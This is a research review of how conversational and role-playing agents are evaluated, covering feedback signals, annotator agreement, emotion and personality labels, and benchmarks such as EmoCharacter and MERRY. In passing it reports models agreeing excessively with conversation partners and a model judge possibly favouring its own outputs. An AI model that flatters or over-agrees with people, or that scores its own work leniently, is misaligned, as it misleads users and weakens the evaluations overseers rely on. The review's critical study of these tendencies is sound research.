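Interjections often serve as feedback, small signals that show listeners are following. If Marco tells a long story about the van and Lena murmurs "mm-hm" without trying to take over the conversation, that is a backchannel. If she asked "The delivery van?", that would be a clarification request. Pilán, Prévot and colleagues (2024) measured such signals in English, Chinese, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Japanese and Norwegian in *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues*.

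The comparison covers 3,475 spontaneous dialogues, with about 602,000 utterances, and the subtitles of 715 films, with about 946,000. The films date from 1990 or later and are mainly dramas, comedies, crime stories, action films and romances. The spontaneous dialogues vary in type. The Japanese and Chinese ones are telephone calls, the Hungarian ones are sociolinguistic interviews, and the German ones are 24 short map tasks between people speaking German as a second language. In a map task, one person guides another along a route, so the task itself calls for frequent checking.

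The team listed cue phrases in each language, drawing on words that were unusually common in very short utterances or at the start of longer ones. In English, these cues appeared in 40–50% of spontaneous utterances and 10–20% of subtitle lines, and the other languages showed a similar contrast. Most of the spontaneous feedback was positive or neutral. The subtitles had very little neutral feedback such as "mm-hm", and a larger share of their feedback was negative or a request for clarification.

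Cue words are ambiguous, so Pilán and colleagues also trained a classifier on Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations, to identify the function of each utterance. It labelled 10.8% of spontaneous English utterances as backchannels, against 3.7% of subtitle lines. In Japanese the figures were 19.0% and 3.7%, but in Norwegian the spontaneous figure was lower, at 2.7% against 3.5%. The researchers attribute the low spontaneous figures in some languages to unusual spellings of sounds like "hmm". The classifier also worked from machine translations of every language except English. Its results therefore support a claim about all eight languages less strongly than the cue-word counts do.

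Six people with experience of linguistic annotation then labelled 24 samples of 300 utterances each. They confirmed that subtitles contain less agreement and acknowledgement and more negative feedback. Consistency between annotators, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.59 for agreeing or accepting, 0.54 for negative feedback and only 0.42 for acknowledgements and backchannels. A language model fine-tuned on the annotators' labels produced the same overall pattern across the full corpora.

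Pilán and colleagues suggest that subtitles contain more negative feedback because disagreement makes better stories. The shortage of "mm-hm" comes partly from subtitlers rather than screenwriters. Subtitles have to fit on the screen, so subtitlers cut repetitions and hesitations that the viewer can hear anyway. CPED has the same problem because its text comes from subtitles, whereas a careful transcript of a *Friends* episode might keep more of the hesitations.

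The team used versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in all eight languages. They fine-tuned some copies on spontaneous dialogue and others on subtitles, and left one in each language without fine-tuning. Each model generated 100 dialogues of about 50 turns. The models that were not fine-tuned produced feedback at rates much closer to the subtitle-trained copies than to the copies trained on spontaneous talk, especially for positive and neutral feedback. Their dialogues lacked the murmured feedback of real conversation and had less negative feedback than the subtitles.

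Results from GPT-2 are weak evidence about current systems. The model predates instruction tuning, and Pilán and colleagues had to begin each dialogue with "Hi!" and "Hi, how are you?" to get it to produce conversation. They expected newer models to behave similarly but did not test any.

### Newer models

The most detailed follow-up is Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter's *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (2025), although it compares models only with spontaneous talk. They took 200 Switchboard calls, in which strangers discussed a set topic, and asked models to write matching calls between speakers of the same age, gender and education. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller chat model called Vicuna, and Wayfarer, which is fine-tuned for role-play. In most versions of the prompt, they told the model to greet and say goodbye properly, and in some they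 also told it to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh".

| Who produced the talk | Words per turn | "Uh-huh" per 100 words | "Oh" per 100 words | Long excerpts that readers took for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Switchboard) | 14.0 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 64% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 52.7 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 35% |
| GPT-4, with "oh" and "uh-huh" instruction | 56.4 | 0.12 | 1.19 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without that instruction | 83.6 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 48% |
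| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with it | 78.3 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 24% |
| Vicuna, with it | 16.7 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 18% |
| Wayfarer, with it | 19.1 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 16% |

"Uh-huh" was almost absent from the model-written conversations, even when the prompt asked for it. When it did occur, it often began a long turn instead of standing alone as it does in telephone calls. The models also agreed too much. In the basic GPT-4 conversations, 24% of turns opened with "absolutely", and a further 7.5% contained "I couldn't agree more". Successive turns by GPT-4 and Claude were much closer in meaning than those of real callers and, unlike the callers' turns, grew closer as the conversation went on.

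Vicuna and Wayfarer came closer than GPT-4 and Claude to the human figures for turn length and similarity. But they wrote each call in one pass because they couldn't produce it turn by turn, while GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn at a time. This procedure may explain part of the difference, which matters when a benchmark is used to claim that a certain model writes more natural dialogue.

These models are now old, but work from 2026 points in a similar direction. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) applied Biber's dimensions to newer models and found them all less involved than the British speakers in the Spoken BNC2014, a corpus of everyday conversation. Quaglio had found the sitcom close to conversation on such dimensions. The two studies used different conversations, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that scripted dialogue can be closer to ordinary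 talk than model-written dialogue is. Pilán and colleagues' result concerns feedback and shouldn't be generalized to language as a whole. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used Biber's method to rank 16 leading models, but on general texts in English and Czech, so the ranking doesn't settle the matter for dialogue.

A closer human counterpart to an agent's role-play is a tabletop role-playing game, where people improvise as characters without a script. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) compared human and model-written game sessions with each other and with conversation and books. The model-written sessions resembled books in their heavy use of noun modifiers, participles and gerunds. They also scored lowest of any group on a measure of cohesion, at 0.007, compared with 0.026 for ordinary conversation and 0.105 for the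 human sessions. Since the human sessions also differed from ordinary conversation, a benchmark for fantasy characters might do better to take its standard from such players than from telephone calls.

Models also have trouble imitating speech that differs from their usual output. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) examined TinyDialogues, a synthetic collection of conversations for children of different ages. In the conversations for two-year-olds, the average utterance was 8.2 tokens, longer than in natural conversation between adults. Nearly all of the excess came from the caregivers' long turns, while the simulated toddlers spoke in shorter utterances than real ones do. By contrast, the turns in the synthetic Turkish dialogue in *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026) were too short. Each was a complete, well-formed sentence, with no pause in the middle, no self-correction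 and no return to an abandoned thought.

### When two tests miss the same thing

Of the newer studies, only *Modeling turn-taking with distant viewing* (2026) compares television with model-generated talk. It measured silences in edited television and in podcasts from NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into spoken discussion. The television dialogue contained little overlapping speech, by design, so that the audience can follow it, and NotebookLM doesn't produce any. In real conversation, people frequently come in early and talk at the same time.

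Overlap and feedback are therefore scarce in both kinds of material, though for different reasons. Suppose Lena's developer tests two agents on hidden lines from the series and on synthetic scenes, and the first agent wins both times. The second result may not confirm the first, because both tests can miss the same problem. A user may say, "So the van, it's, no, he's, he's sold it," and expect a brief "Oh no" before going on. If neither test contains a moment like that, neither penalizes an agent that interrupts with a polished paragraph, and both could favor the agent that is harder to talk to.

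Agreement between the two tests tells us something about what both cover, such as keeping to Lena's temper or remembering her brother. It is weak evidence of realism because the tests' errors aren't independent.

Scripted and model-written talk seem to misrepresent conflict in opposite ways. Films exaggerate disagreement, if Pilán and colleagues are right about stories, while models understate it. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that simulated group discussions avoided conflict and contained fewer words about social relations than human discussions, and more about reasoning, achievement and power. An agent that handles arguments badly could therefore score poorly on television scenes and well on synthetic ones. Such a difference in scores may be more useful to a developer than another matching result, because it indicates where to look for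 problems.

How much the missing feedback matters depends on the medium. A voice agent that can't recognise "mm-hm" may stop talking every time the user makes an encouraging noise. People have less reason to give such feedback in typed chat. In the one typed English corpus that Pilán and colleagues studied, in which several people negotiate by text, their classifier found feedback in only 8.8% of messages, compared with about 9% to 13% in English film subtitles, depending on genre and audience. This evidence is limited, since it comes from one negotiation corpus and a classifier trained on telephone speech, but it suggests that scripts may be more realistic for a text-only companion than the comparison with telephone calls implies.

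### From counts to behaviour

Developers can prompt a model to add surface features of speech. *DuplexGen* (2026) describes prompting a model to rewrite text dialogues in a spoken style, after which the simulated users' fillers looked much like those in Switchboard. Repetitions remained rarer, which the developers accepted because too many would distract from turn-taking, the subject of their work. They also deliberately kept the assistant's lines fluent. A human rate of "um" may therefore result only from the prompt, and developers can have good reasons to keep the rate low.

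Word frequency also doesn't show whether a word is in the right place. In Mayor and colleagues' study, Claude came close to the human rate of "oh" when instructed to use it, but did so by starting 77% of its turns with the word. Readers took its long excerpts for human half as often as those from Claude without the instruction. Wayfarer was among the closest to the real callers in turn length but did worst with readers. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were only a handful of excerpts from each source, but coming close to the human counts clearly didn't guarantee a convincing conversation.

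Readers are also an imperfect standard. In the same study, they judged the openings of real telephone calls to be machine-written 71% of the time. People may expect written conversation to resemble scripted dialogue. If so, they could give higher "naturalness" ratings to dialogue with the tidiness that separates scripts from speech.

Live typed conversation can give a different result. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. This doesn't contradict the telephone study, because replying to a person is a different task from writing both sides of a call. Most corpus comparisons examine dialogue in which the model wrote both sides, although users encounter models that reply to them.

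Some researchers are building measures aimed more directly at a model's conversational behaviour. Silem, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Spoken Language Features in Conversational Models*, propose statistics for repetitions, hesitations and feedback, and apply them to models fine-tuned on spoken English and French. Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Persona*, go beyond such features. They score dialogues on qualities adapted from a clinical assessment of social communication, including emotional congruence and joint attention, which is roughly whether the speakers attend to the same thing. They then calculate how far a dialogue's profile of scores x lies from the average human profile μ, using the Mahalanobis distance:

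d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here Σ represents how much each score varies among human dialogues and how the scores vary together, so an unusual combination of scores is weighted more heavily than a common one. In three datasets of people talking to models, the models were fluent but weaker than people at expressing emotion and at joint attention.

Scoring by distance still makes the average person the target. Lena is proud and sarcastic, and hides her worry, so a faithful performance should differ from that average. A small distance could mean either that the agent talks naturally or that it has stopped playing Lena.

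## Annotation studies: how reliable human and model labels are

Every test described so far relies on labels that people or models assigned. Researchers check human labels by having several annotators label the same lines independently and counting how often their answers match. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since annotators can make the same mistake. But if annotators rarely agree on what Lena feels when she says "Lovely. You can carry the cake", a developer learns little about an agent from its failure to match the label.

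### Kappa and alpha

Some matches happen by luck. Two people who each call half of all lines neutral will often coincide even if they assign their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of lines on which the two annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose each annotator labels half the lines neutral and a tenth with each of five emotions. Pₑ is then 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. If they agree on 60% of the lines, κ = (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 0.43, which means their agreement is 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

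Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, so it can handle missing ratings and treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Researchers often call values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and those from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial.

These bands are only a rough guide because kappa depends on the mix of labels. If the same two annotators called 80% of lines neutral and used each of the five emotions for 4%, chance agreement would be about 0.65. Agreement on 60% of lines would then be worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.14. Comparisons of kappa between datasets with very different shares of neutral lines therefore need care.

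### Emotion labels from text and from video

*EmotionLines* (Chen, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34 for the crowd workers who labelled the *Friends* transcripts. Kappa was also 0.34 when the researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 private Facebook Messenger conversations between friends, so low agreement is not peculiar to sitcom writing. The private messages were neutral more often than the scripts (67% of lines against 45%), so the workers probably had to agree more often on the messages to reach the same kappa.

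MELD's three graduate students, who watched the clips, reached a kappa of 0.43. Most of their labels matched the old ones, but many lines previously labelled "non-neutral" now received a specific emotion. The number of lines labelled as anger rose from 772 to 1,607, and sadness from 498 to 1,002, while neutral hardly changed. Video probably helps annotators, as Poria and colleagues infer from the higher kappa, but they also replaced crowd workers with graduate students briefed with examples, so some of the improvement may be due to the annotators.

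MELD reports that its annotators left only 89 lines unresolved, against 2,772 in EmotionLines. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because EmotionLines had a stricter rule. It marked a line as unresolved, under the label "non-neutral", if its five workers chose more than two different emotions, even if three of them agreed. MELD's team dropped a line only if all three annotators differed. If 60% of viewers would call a line anger, 20% disgust and 20% sadness, three annotators would all disagree about 14% of the time, but five would choose all three emotions about 41% of the time. The same line would therefore be left unresolved almost three times as often under EmotionLines' rule.

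MELD's annotators split three ways on some lines. "You know? Forget it!" received one vote each for sadness, disgust and anger, and "Or, call an ambulance" was labelled as anger, surprise and neutral. The team removed such lines along with the 11 dialogues that contained them. However, "You know? Forget it!" appears with the label "sadness" in the paper's sample of the finished dataset, so the disputed line may have survived, unless the show uses the words twice.

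EmoryNLP, the other set of emotion labels for *Friends*, has much lower agreement. Zahiri and Choi (2017), in *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave four crowd workers the text and seven choices: sad, mad, scared, powerful, peaceful, joyful and neutral. Kappa was 0.14, and all four workers agreed on only 6% of the lines. For the first quarter of the work, they had offered 37 emotions, and kappa was 0.008, very close to chance.

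At least two workers chose the same label for 29% of lines when two workers labeled each line, 62% with three, and 85% with four. The paper concludes from this that more annotators could improve quality. But adding workers makes a match more likely even if the labels are no more reliable, and kappa stayed at 0.14 throughout.

About a quarter of EmoryNLP's lines had no winning label, so the team used the label from the worker whose choices on other lines were closest to the majority. The finished dataset does not distinguish these lines from the rest. PELD has the same problem because it borrows EmoryNLP's labels. EmoryNLP's workers also labeled 13% of lines as scared, which helps to explain why fear is more common in PELD than in MELD. That figure is probably high partly because EmoryNLP has no label for surprise, so workers had to give a startled "Oh my god" a different label.

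### The 2026 re-annotation study

In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) tested whether new annotators would agree with the original labels. They took 200 lines from each of four datasets: MELD, EmoryNLP, DailyDialog (everyday two-person conversations) and IEMOCAP (scripted and improvised scenes performed by actors). Four new annotators each chose one emotion per line from the dataset's own list. The researchers counted the original label as a fifth vote.

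At least four of the five votes matched on only 35% of lines, and most of those lines were neutral. Most lines had two or three matching votes. Fear, disgust, sadness, "peaceful" and "powerful" appeared mainly among the disputed lines. The fear and sadness labels, which an emotional-support benchmark would especially need, may therefore be among its least reliable.

The 35% probably doesn't apply to the datasets as a whole. Ben Khalifa and colleagues made sure that every emotion appeared in their samples. In DailyDialog, 83% of lines are neutral, so their sample likely includes more lines with rare emotions than a random sample would. People agree more on neutral lines, so agreement across the full dataset could be higher.

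The study's kappas, averaged over all pairs of annotators, are 0.43 for MELD, 0.14 for EmoryNLP, 0.29 for DailyDialog and 0.27 for IEMOCAP. To two decimal places, the first two match the values that the datasets' creators published years earlier, despite new annotators, a much smaller sample and, for MELD, a different version of kappa. The researchers also describe the MELD value as obtained "with the help of multimodal information", a phrase that fits MELD's original annotation. The match could be a coincidence, but the published figures may have been carried over. Until this is clear, the two values shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The IEMOCAP figure differs from the original kappa, which Poria and colleagues give as 0.40. The study's counts of matching votes are unaffected either way.

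The researchers then looked for causes by marking 100 lines per dataset for features such as unclear intent, several intents at once, missing context and the absence of any emotional word. Lines with two or three matching votes often had these features. A simple classifier used the features to predict whether agreement would be low, medium or high, and was right for 84% of MELD's test lines but only 58% of EmoryNLP's. The researchers' description implies that they held back a quarter of the 100 lines, so each test set probably had about 25. Most lines fall into the medium group, so always guessing "medium" might have done nearly as well. Lines on which all five votes differed showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers' explanation doesn't account for.

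### Noise, or more than one right answer

Dataset builders have usually treated disagreement as noise, so they take a majority vote, have the line annotated again, or discard it. This makes sense when annotators are careless or lack information. MELD's annotators could see and hear the scenes, and they agreed more often than EmotionLines' annotators did, which suggests that missing information is part of the problem. But their agreement was still low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43.

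Annotators may also disagree because several emotions are plausible at once. A proud woman whose brother has just sold the van may well be angry, worried and a little disgusted, and a viewer who reports any of these has understood the scene. Zahiri and Choi acknowledged in 2017 that annotators often choose different but acceptable emotions for the same line. Ben Khalifa and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't be penalized for a plausible answer.

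They therefore counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the human labels. Eight models scored between 0.74 and 0.93 on EmoryNLP under this rule. In an earlier test against the original labels, none of four models scored above 0.39. The two tests used different measures and samples, but much of the rise comes from the easier rule. If five people use three of the seven labels for a line, a random guess counts as correct 43% of the time. "Neutral" is often among the accepted answers, so a model can score well by defaulting to it.

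A fairer method would keep all the votes. If three people hear anger and two hear disgust, an answer of disgust could get two fifths of a mark, and fear would get nothing. Researchers could also ask the same people to label the same lines again a few weeks later, to find out how much of the disagreement is noise. People who change their answers at random are unreliable, but two people who each repeat a different answer do see the line differently.

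*Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026) presents a dataset that describes emotional states in free text instead of using a fixed list of labels. When annotators assigned standard emotions to these descriptions, Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, higher than for MELD. It was 0.56 for surprise but only 0.23 for disgust. Describing emotions in free text seems to improve agreement, though people still disagree about which category a description belongs to.

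### Personality labels

People agree well about characters when the dialogue states the facts, because a line such as "I've run this bakery for nine years" needs little interpretation. *Speaker Profiling in Multiparty Conversations* (2023) had annotators mark which lines in MELD reveal something about a speaker, such as a job, a relationship or something they like. Agreement (alpha) was 0.83 for spotting these lines and 0.71 for naming the type of information.

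Big Five traits are harder to label because annotators have to infer them from behaviour. To build FriendsPersona for *Automatic Text-based Personality Recognition on Monologues and Multiparty Dialogues*, Jiang, Zhang and Choi (2019) used software to find short stretches of dialogue in which one character does most of the talking. Three crowd workers read each stretch and scored the character −1, 0 or 1 on every trait. The researchers added the three scores and split the totals at the median into high and low, so one worker's change from 0 to 1 can change the label.

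Agreement among the three workers was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21. The paper also reports an average kappa of 0.55 between pairs of workers. The two values should be close if they come from the same ratings, and the paper doesn't explain the gap, so the lower one is safer to use. The paper's best classifiers beat always guessing the more common label by only about 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the trait. Unreliable labels could explain this small margin, but so could weak classifiers.

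PELD averages these ratings, which reduces random errors but not errors the workers share. Joey's oddly unsociable profile in PELD may therefore reflect something many workers had in common, such as judging a comic performance from the text alone.

CPED and PersonalityEvd used better-qualified annotators, but it is harder to tell how far they agreed. For CPED, Chen and colleagues had psychology experts fill in a full questionnaire for each character after labelling the dialogues from a series. The three kappas in the paper (0.658, 0.632 and 0.646) measure how consistently three other experts rated replies written by a model, not how reliable the dataset's labels are.

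Three PersonalityEvd annotators rated each speaker independently, then discussed their scores and evidence to reach a consensus. Discussion can correct a careless reading, but it can also let the most confident annotator decide the label. The final label doesn't show whether all three agreed from the start. Five psychology students per sample later rated the finished explanations for plausibility, giving them an average of 4.3 out of 5, but this doesn't measure whether the students would have reached the same conclusions independently. They may accept a well-argued case that a speaker is highly neurotic, even if they would have called her calm after watching the scenes themselves.

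GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of the labels, and annotators kept most of them in edited form. This adds a further difficulty, because an annotator who sees "high neuroticism" before reading a dialogue may look for anxiety and find it. GPT-4's role in drafting the labels also makes its later performance less surprising than *Revealing Personality Traits* suggests. Without any training on the task, it came close to the accuracy of the specially trained models.

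A fictional character's trait rating also means something different from a real person's questionnaire score, even if both come from the same 60 items. A real person draws on years of experience and on private thoughts when answering. She may know that she lies awake worrying, which her colleagues never see, or she may flatter herself. Researchers can compare her answers with her friends' ratings or her later behavior.

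Lena is fictional, so she can't report whether she lies awake, and her neuroticism consists of what viewers perceive in her scenes. Viewers' ratings are the right standard for testing whether an agent resembles her, because the agent is also meant to create an impression. They would be a poor basis for claims about how neurotic people talk, since a writer may have given Lena a nervous habit to set up a joke.

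The scale also differs. PersonalityEvd splits its scores at the median of its own 72 speakers, so "low neuroticism" means low compared with other characters in Chinese television dramas. A character with this label could still be more volatile than most viewers.

### When the label is an instruction

In synthetic dialogue, the label comes from the prompt. A developer asks a model for a worried reply from a character and stores the result with the label "worried". The label records only what the developer asked for. Because it has a single source, there is no disagreement between annotators to measure with kappa.

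A line written as "worried" may not seem worried to readers. To find out, a developer needs to show the lines to people who don't know the instructions and ask them what the speaker feels. Suppose readers hear worry in 60 of 100 such lines, anger in 25 and nothing in particular in 15. By their judgment, 40 labels are wrong. The developer should also measure how well the readers agree with one another, because a generator can hardly be expected to match people more closely than they match each other.

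High agreement may also mean that the lines are too easy to label. "I'm so worried about the van, Marco!" would get nearly perfect agreement because the speaker names the emotion. Ben Khalifa and colleagues found that their disputed lines often contained no explicit emotional word, and such lines can hold much of a character's charm. A developer who keeps only the synthetic lines that everyone agrees on may discard Lena's sarcasm as well as the generator's mistakes.

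Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025), in *Style Amnesia*, provide direct evidence that a model can stop following an instruction about emotion. At the start of a conversation, they told five speech models to sound sad, happy, angry or neutral throughout. Each model talked to a simulated user about 100 topics, with four replies per conversation, and an automatic classifier labelled the emotion in its voice. They compared the share of first replies with the right emotion to the shares for later replies.

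For GPT-4o mini, the share of replies that sounded sad fell by an average of 65.3 percentage points after the first reply, and the share that sounded angry fell by 34.7. For GPT-4o and Gemini Live, the drops for these two emotions were between 13.7 and 26.7 points. Two open models had smaller drops for anger, but only because they had rarely sounded angry in the first place. The models usually shifted to a happy or neutral voice. When prompted, they could still state the instruction they were no longer following.

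A developer who labelled those conversations from the instructions would have mislabelled many of the later replies. The result concerns tone of voice, so written dialogue may behave differently, and it depends on a classifier that makes mistakes. A separate system that received the style instruction before every reply lost no more than 3 points. Repeating the instruction for each line should therefore make the labels more trustworthy, though somebody still has to check them.

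### How well model judges agree with people

Instead of asking a model judge for a plain mark from 1 to 5 with a reason, Wang and colleagues tried something more structured for MERRY. Their judges look for evidence that a reply fits the character and, separately, for evidence that it doesn't. A fixed rule then turns the findings into a mark:

- 5 if there is only supporting evidence;
- 4 if there is both kinds but more in support;
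- 3 if the two are equal;
- 2 if there is both kinds but more against;
- 1 if there is only evidence against.

If the judge finds no evidence either way, the reply gets no mark. The judges apply this procedure to the character's experiences, characteristics and relationships. The final score is the average of the scores from two models, GPT-5.2 and Doubao-Seed-1.6.

Three graduate students marked 100 sampled replies, and Wang and colleagues compared the students' average marks with the judges' marks. The table shows the resulting alpha values.

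| Method | Judge | Experiences | Characteristics | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Average of both | 0.745 | 0.619 | 0.721 |
| Finding evidence | GPT-5.2 | 0.631 | 0.552 | 0.619 |
| Finding evidence | Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.503 | 0.443 | 0.492 |
| Plain marks with reasons | Average of both | 0.558 | 0.386 | 0.482 |
| Plain marks with reasons | GPT-5.2 | 0.490 | 0.354 | 0.407 |
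| Plain marks with reasons | Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.367 | 0.238 | 0.339 |

Finding evidence raised agreement by roughly 0.2 on each quality, and averaging two judges also helped. Under both methods, GPT-5.2 agreed with the students more closely than Doubao did. All the judges did worst on characteristics, which require the same kind of inference that makes personality hard for human annotators to label.

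Part of the evidence-finding judges' advantage may come from the design of the test. The students they were compared with followed the same instructions to look for evidence in both directions, and the same rule turned their findings into marks. The plain-marking judges didn't share this procedure. Comparing both kinds of judge with a second group of people who give ordinary marks from 1 to 5 would show how much of the advantage remains.

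The rule about missing evidence can also inflate scores. If an agent playing Lena answers "Okay" to everything, a judge may find nothing for or against her character, and those replies drop out of the average. An agent that is usually bland and only occasionally recognisable as Lena could therefore get an excellent score.

MERRY also uses models to recognise emotion in the replies. Five models each label a reply twice, and a label is kept if at least seven of the ten votes agree. Agreement between the models and a panel of five people (alpha) was 0.70 for facial expressions, 0.66 for body movements, 0.71 for voice and 0.72 for all of these combined with the words. These values measure agreement between the two panels' collective decisions, with split votes marked as ambiguous, so they are not directly comparable with MELD's 0.43, which measures agreement between individual viewers. Another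 difference is that MERRY's replies include written descriptions of the speaker's face and voice.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues showed each judge model a line and one emotion at a time, and asked whether that emotion was plausible. Agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.32 for one judge on IEMOCAP to 0.67 for another on DailyDialog. The researchers describe the judges as cautious because their false-positive rates, from 14% to 32%, are low. But in every row of their results, the false-positive rate is exactly 1 minus the accuracy, so the column may contain the overall error rate instead. If it does, the study doesn't show how often judges accept an emotion that no human annotator chose.

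### When the generator and the judge share a bias

A model judge can agree with the model that generated the dialogue because both make the same mistake. Suppose the generator writes a line and labels it worried, but most people would hear it as irritated. A judge trained on similar text may also label it worried. The two labels then match, and the scores don't reveal the error.

Using a different company's model as the judge reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. When Ben Khalifa and colleagues compared eight models, the models converged on the same emotion for 59% to 69% of lines, depending on the dataset. Between 76% and 86% of these shared answers were neutral or positive. The models often gave disgust and fear a more common label, so a panel of them could agree on the wrong emotion for a frightened user. MERRY's ten votes also come from only five models, so they represent at most five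 independent judgments, and fewer if the models have learned the same labeling tendencies.

MERRY uses some models in several roles. Doubao-Seed-1.6 helped to build the dataset, then served on the panel that recognises emotions and as one of the two judges of role consistency. The agents under test include other models from the Doubao, GPT and Gemini families, and each of these families has a model on the emotion panel. People checked much of the data, and the tests against human raters offer some protection against bias. But MERRY reports agreement over the whole sample, which could hide a preference for one family.

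*Revealing Personality Traits* tested for this kind of favouritism by having GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet mark the same explanations of characters' behaviour. Claude's marks were slightly higher throughout, and the paper concludes that GPT-4 doesn't inflate marks for its own work. But Claude could simply give higher marks in general. The results for individual models are stronger evidence, because GPT-4 marked its own explanations 0.28 points lower than Claude did, but two other models' explanations only about 0.12 points lower. The comparison covers one task and two older models. The marks also measure closeness to reference explanations that GPT-4 drafted and humans corrected, so any errors left in the references could still raise GPT-4's marks from either judge.

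## Experiments that score agents against a recorded character

EmoCharacter (2025) and MERRY (2026) both hide a television character's line and compare the emotion of the agent's reply with the character's. In EmoCharacter, Feng and colleagues use the emotion the agent names, whereas in MERRY, Wang and colleagues have their panel of language models judge the emotion. An agent may name anger and then write something quite mild. The panel can catch this mismatch, but its own mistakes affect the score.

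### How the scores work

Emotional consistency compares the agent with the character line by line. The strict version is a weighted F1 score that counts only exact matches. Feng and colleagues' main version adds partial credit, based on how far apart two emotions lie on the scales of pleasantness, arousal and dominance (how far the person feels in control). If the character's emotion is i and the agent's is j, the credit is

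credit(i, j) = e^(−2d(i, j)) / Σₖ e^(−2d(i, k))

Here d is the distance between two emotions, and the sum runs over every emotion k except i.

In the bakery scene, where the label on Lena's line was anger, this formula gives an agent 0.42 of a match for disgust, 0.18 for fear and 0.05 for joy. Neutral gets 0.15 because it is in the middle of all three scales, while sadness gets 0.09. An agent that doesn't react to Marco's confession therefore gets more credit than one that is sad about it. Wang and colleagues argued that fixed positions for emotions introduce bias across languages, contexts and characters, so they dropped this version and kept only the strict and lenient ones.

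Each row of an emotion transition matrix gives the probabilities of a character's next emotion, given the current one. Suppose Lena stays angry after 70% of her angry turns, becomes neutral after 20% and worried after 10%. Suppose also that the figures for the agent playing her are 40%, 50% and 10%.

Distribution divergence measures the gap between two such tables. MERRY uses the Hellinger distance, which for one pair of distributions P and Q is

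H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

The square roots of Lena's probabilities are 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316, and those of the agent's are 0.632, 0.707 and 0.316. The differences are 0.204, −0.260 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.109, the square root of that is 0.331, and dividing by √2 gives about 0.23. The scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Feng and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, so the two papers' values are not comparable.

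MERRY also separates emotional changes between turns from those within a reply. A reply with two parts, such as "Lovely. You can carry the cake", can begin in one emotion and end in another.

Character discrepancy measures whether the agent's characters differ from one another as much as the original characters do. The researchers average the distances between the tables of every pair of original characters, do the same for the agent's versions, and subtract the original average from the agent's. A positive result means the agent exaggerates the differences, and a negative one means its characters are too alike.

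An agent can score well on either measure without portraying the characters accurately. One that swapped Lena's temperament with Marco's would get a perfect character discrepancy of zero. One that ignored the conversation and drew each emotion at random from Lena's table would get a nearly perfect divergence score. The tables describe a character's emotional habits, and only the line-by-line score tests whether an emotion suits the scene.

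### Six *Friends* characters and the models of 2024

EmoCharacter is an early result, and its seven models all date from 2024 or before: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3, and two models built for role-play, Doubao-character and WestLake. Each model played the six main characters of *Friends* in about 650 three-line exchanges from PELD. The team also ran about 700 longer two-person dialogues from MELD, but left out WestLake's results on these because the model often gave irrelevant responses.

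The models answered first with no information about the character, then with each of two role prompts, from the RoleLLM and ChatHaruhi projects, which name the character and add a short description. GPT-4o's emotional consistency fell from 0.484 without a role prompt to 0.422 with the RoleLLM prompt and 0.423 with the ChatHaruhi prompt. The score fell for every model under both prompts, in both the short exchanges and the longer dialogues. Feng and colleagues asked for the emotion before, alongside or after the reply and reported the best of the three formats. This could inflate some results, but GPT-4o's score dropped in all three formats.

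The prompts did make the agent's wording more like the character's, even though its replies felt less like the script to a reader. On a measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.208 to 0.230 with the RoleLLM prompt, and to 0.289 when the researchers also told the model the correct emotion.

Feng and colleagues found that the role-playing agents mostly chose neutral, joy or surprise and rarely chose negative emotions. They suggest two causes: training on human feedback, which may favour pleasant answers, and character descriptions that stress good qualities. The descriptions in the paper's appendix fit the second explanation. For example, Joey's description lists affability, loyalty and an optimistic outlook, which gives an agent little help in playing a scene where he is furious.

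The RoleLLM prompt also instructs the model to show its personality traits accurately in its answers, which encourages overacting. With this prompt, GPT-4o's character discrepancy rose from −0.26 to 2.80, meaning that it greatly exaggerated the differences between the six friends. The drop in emotional consistency may therefore be due as much to these two prompts as to role-playing in general.

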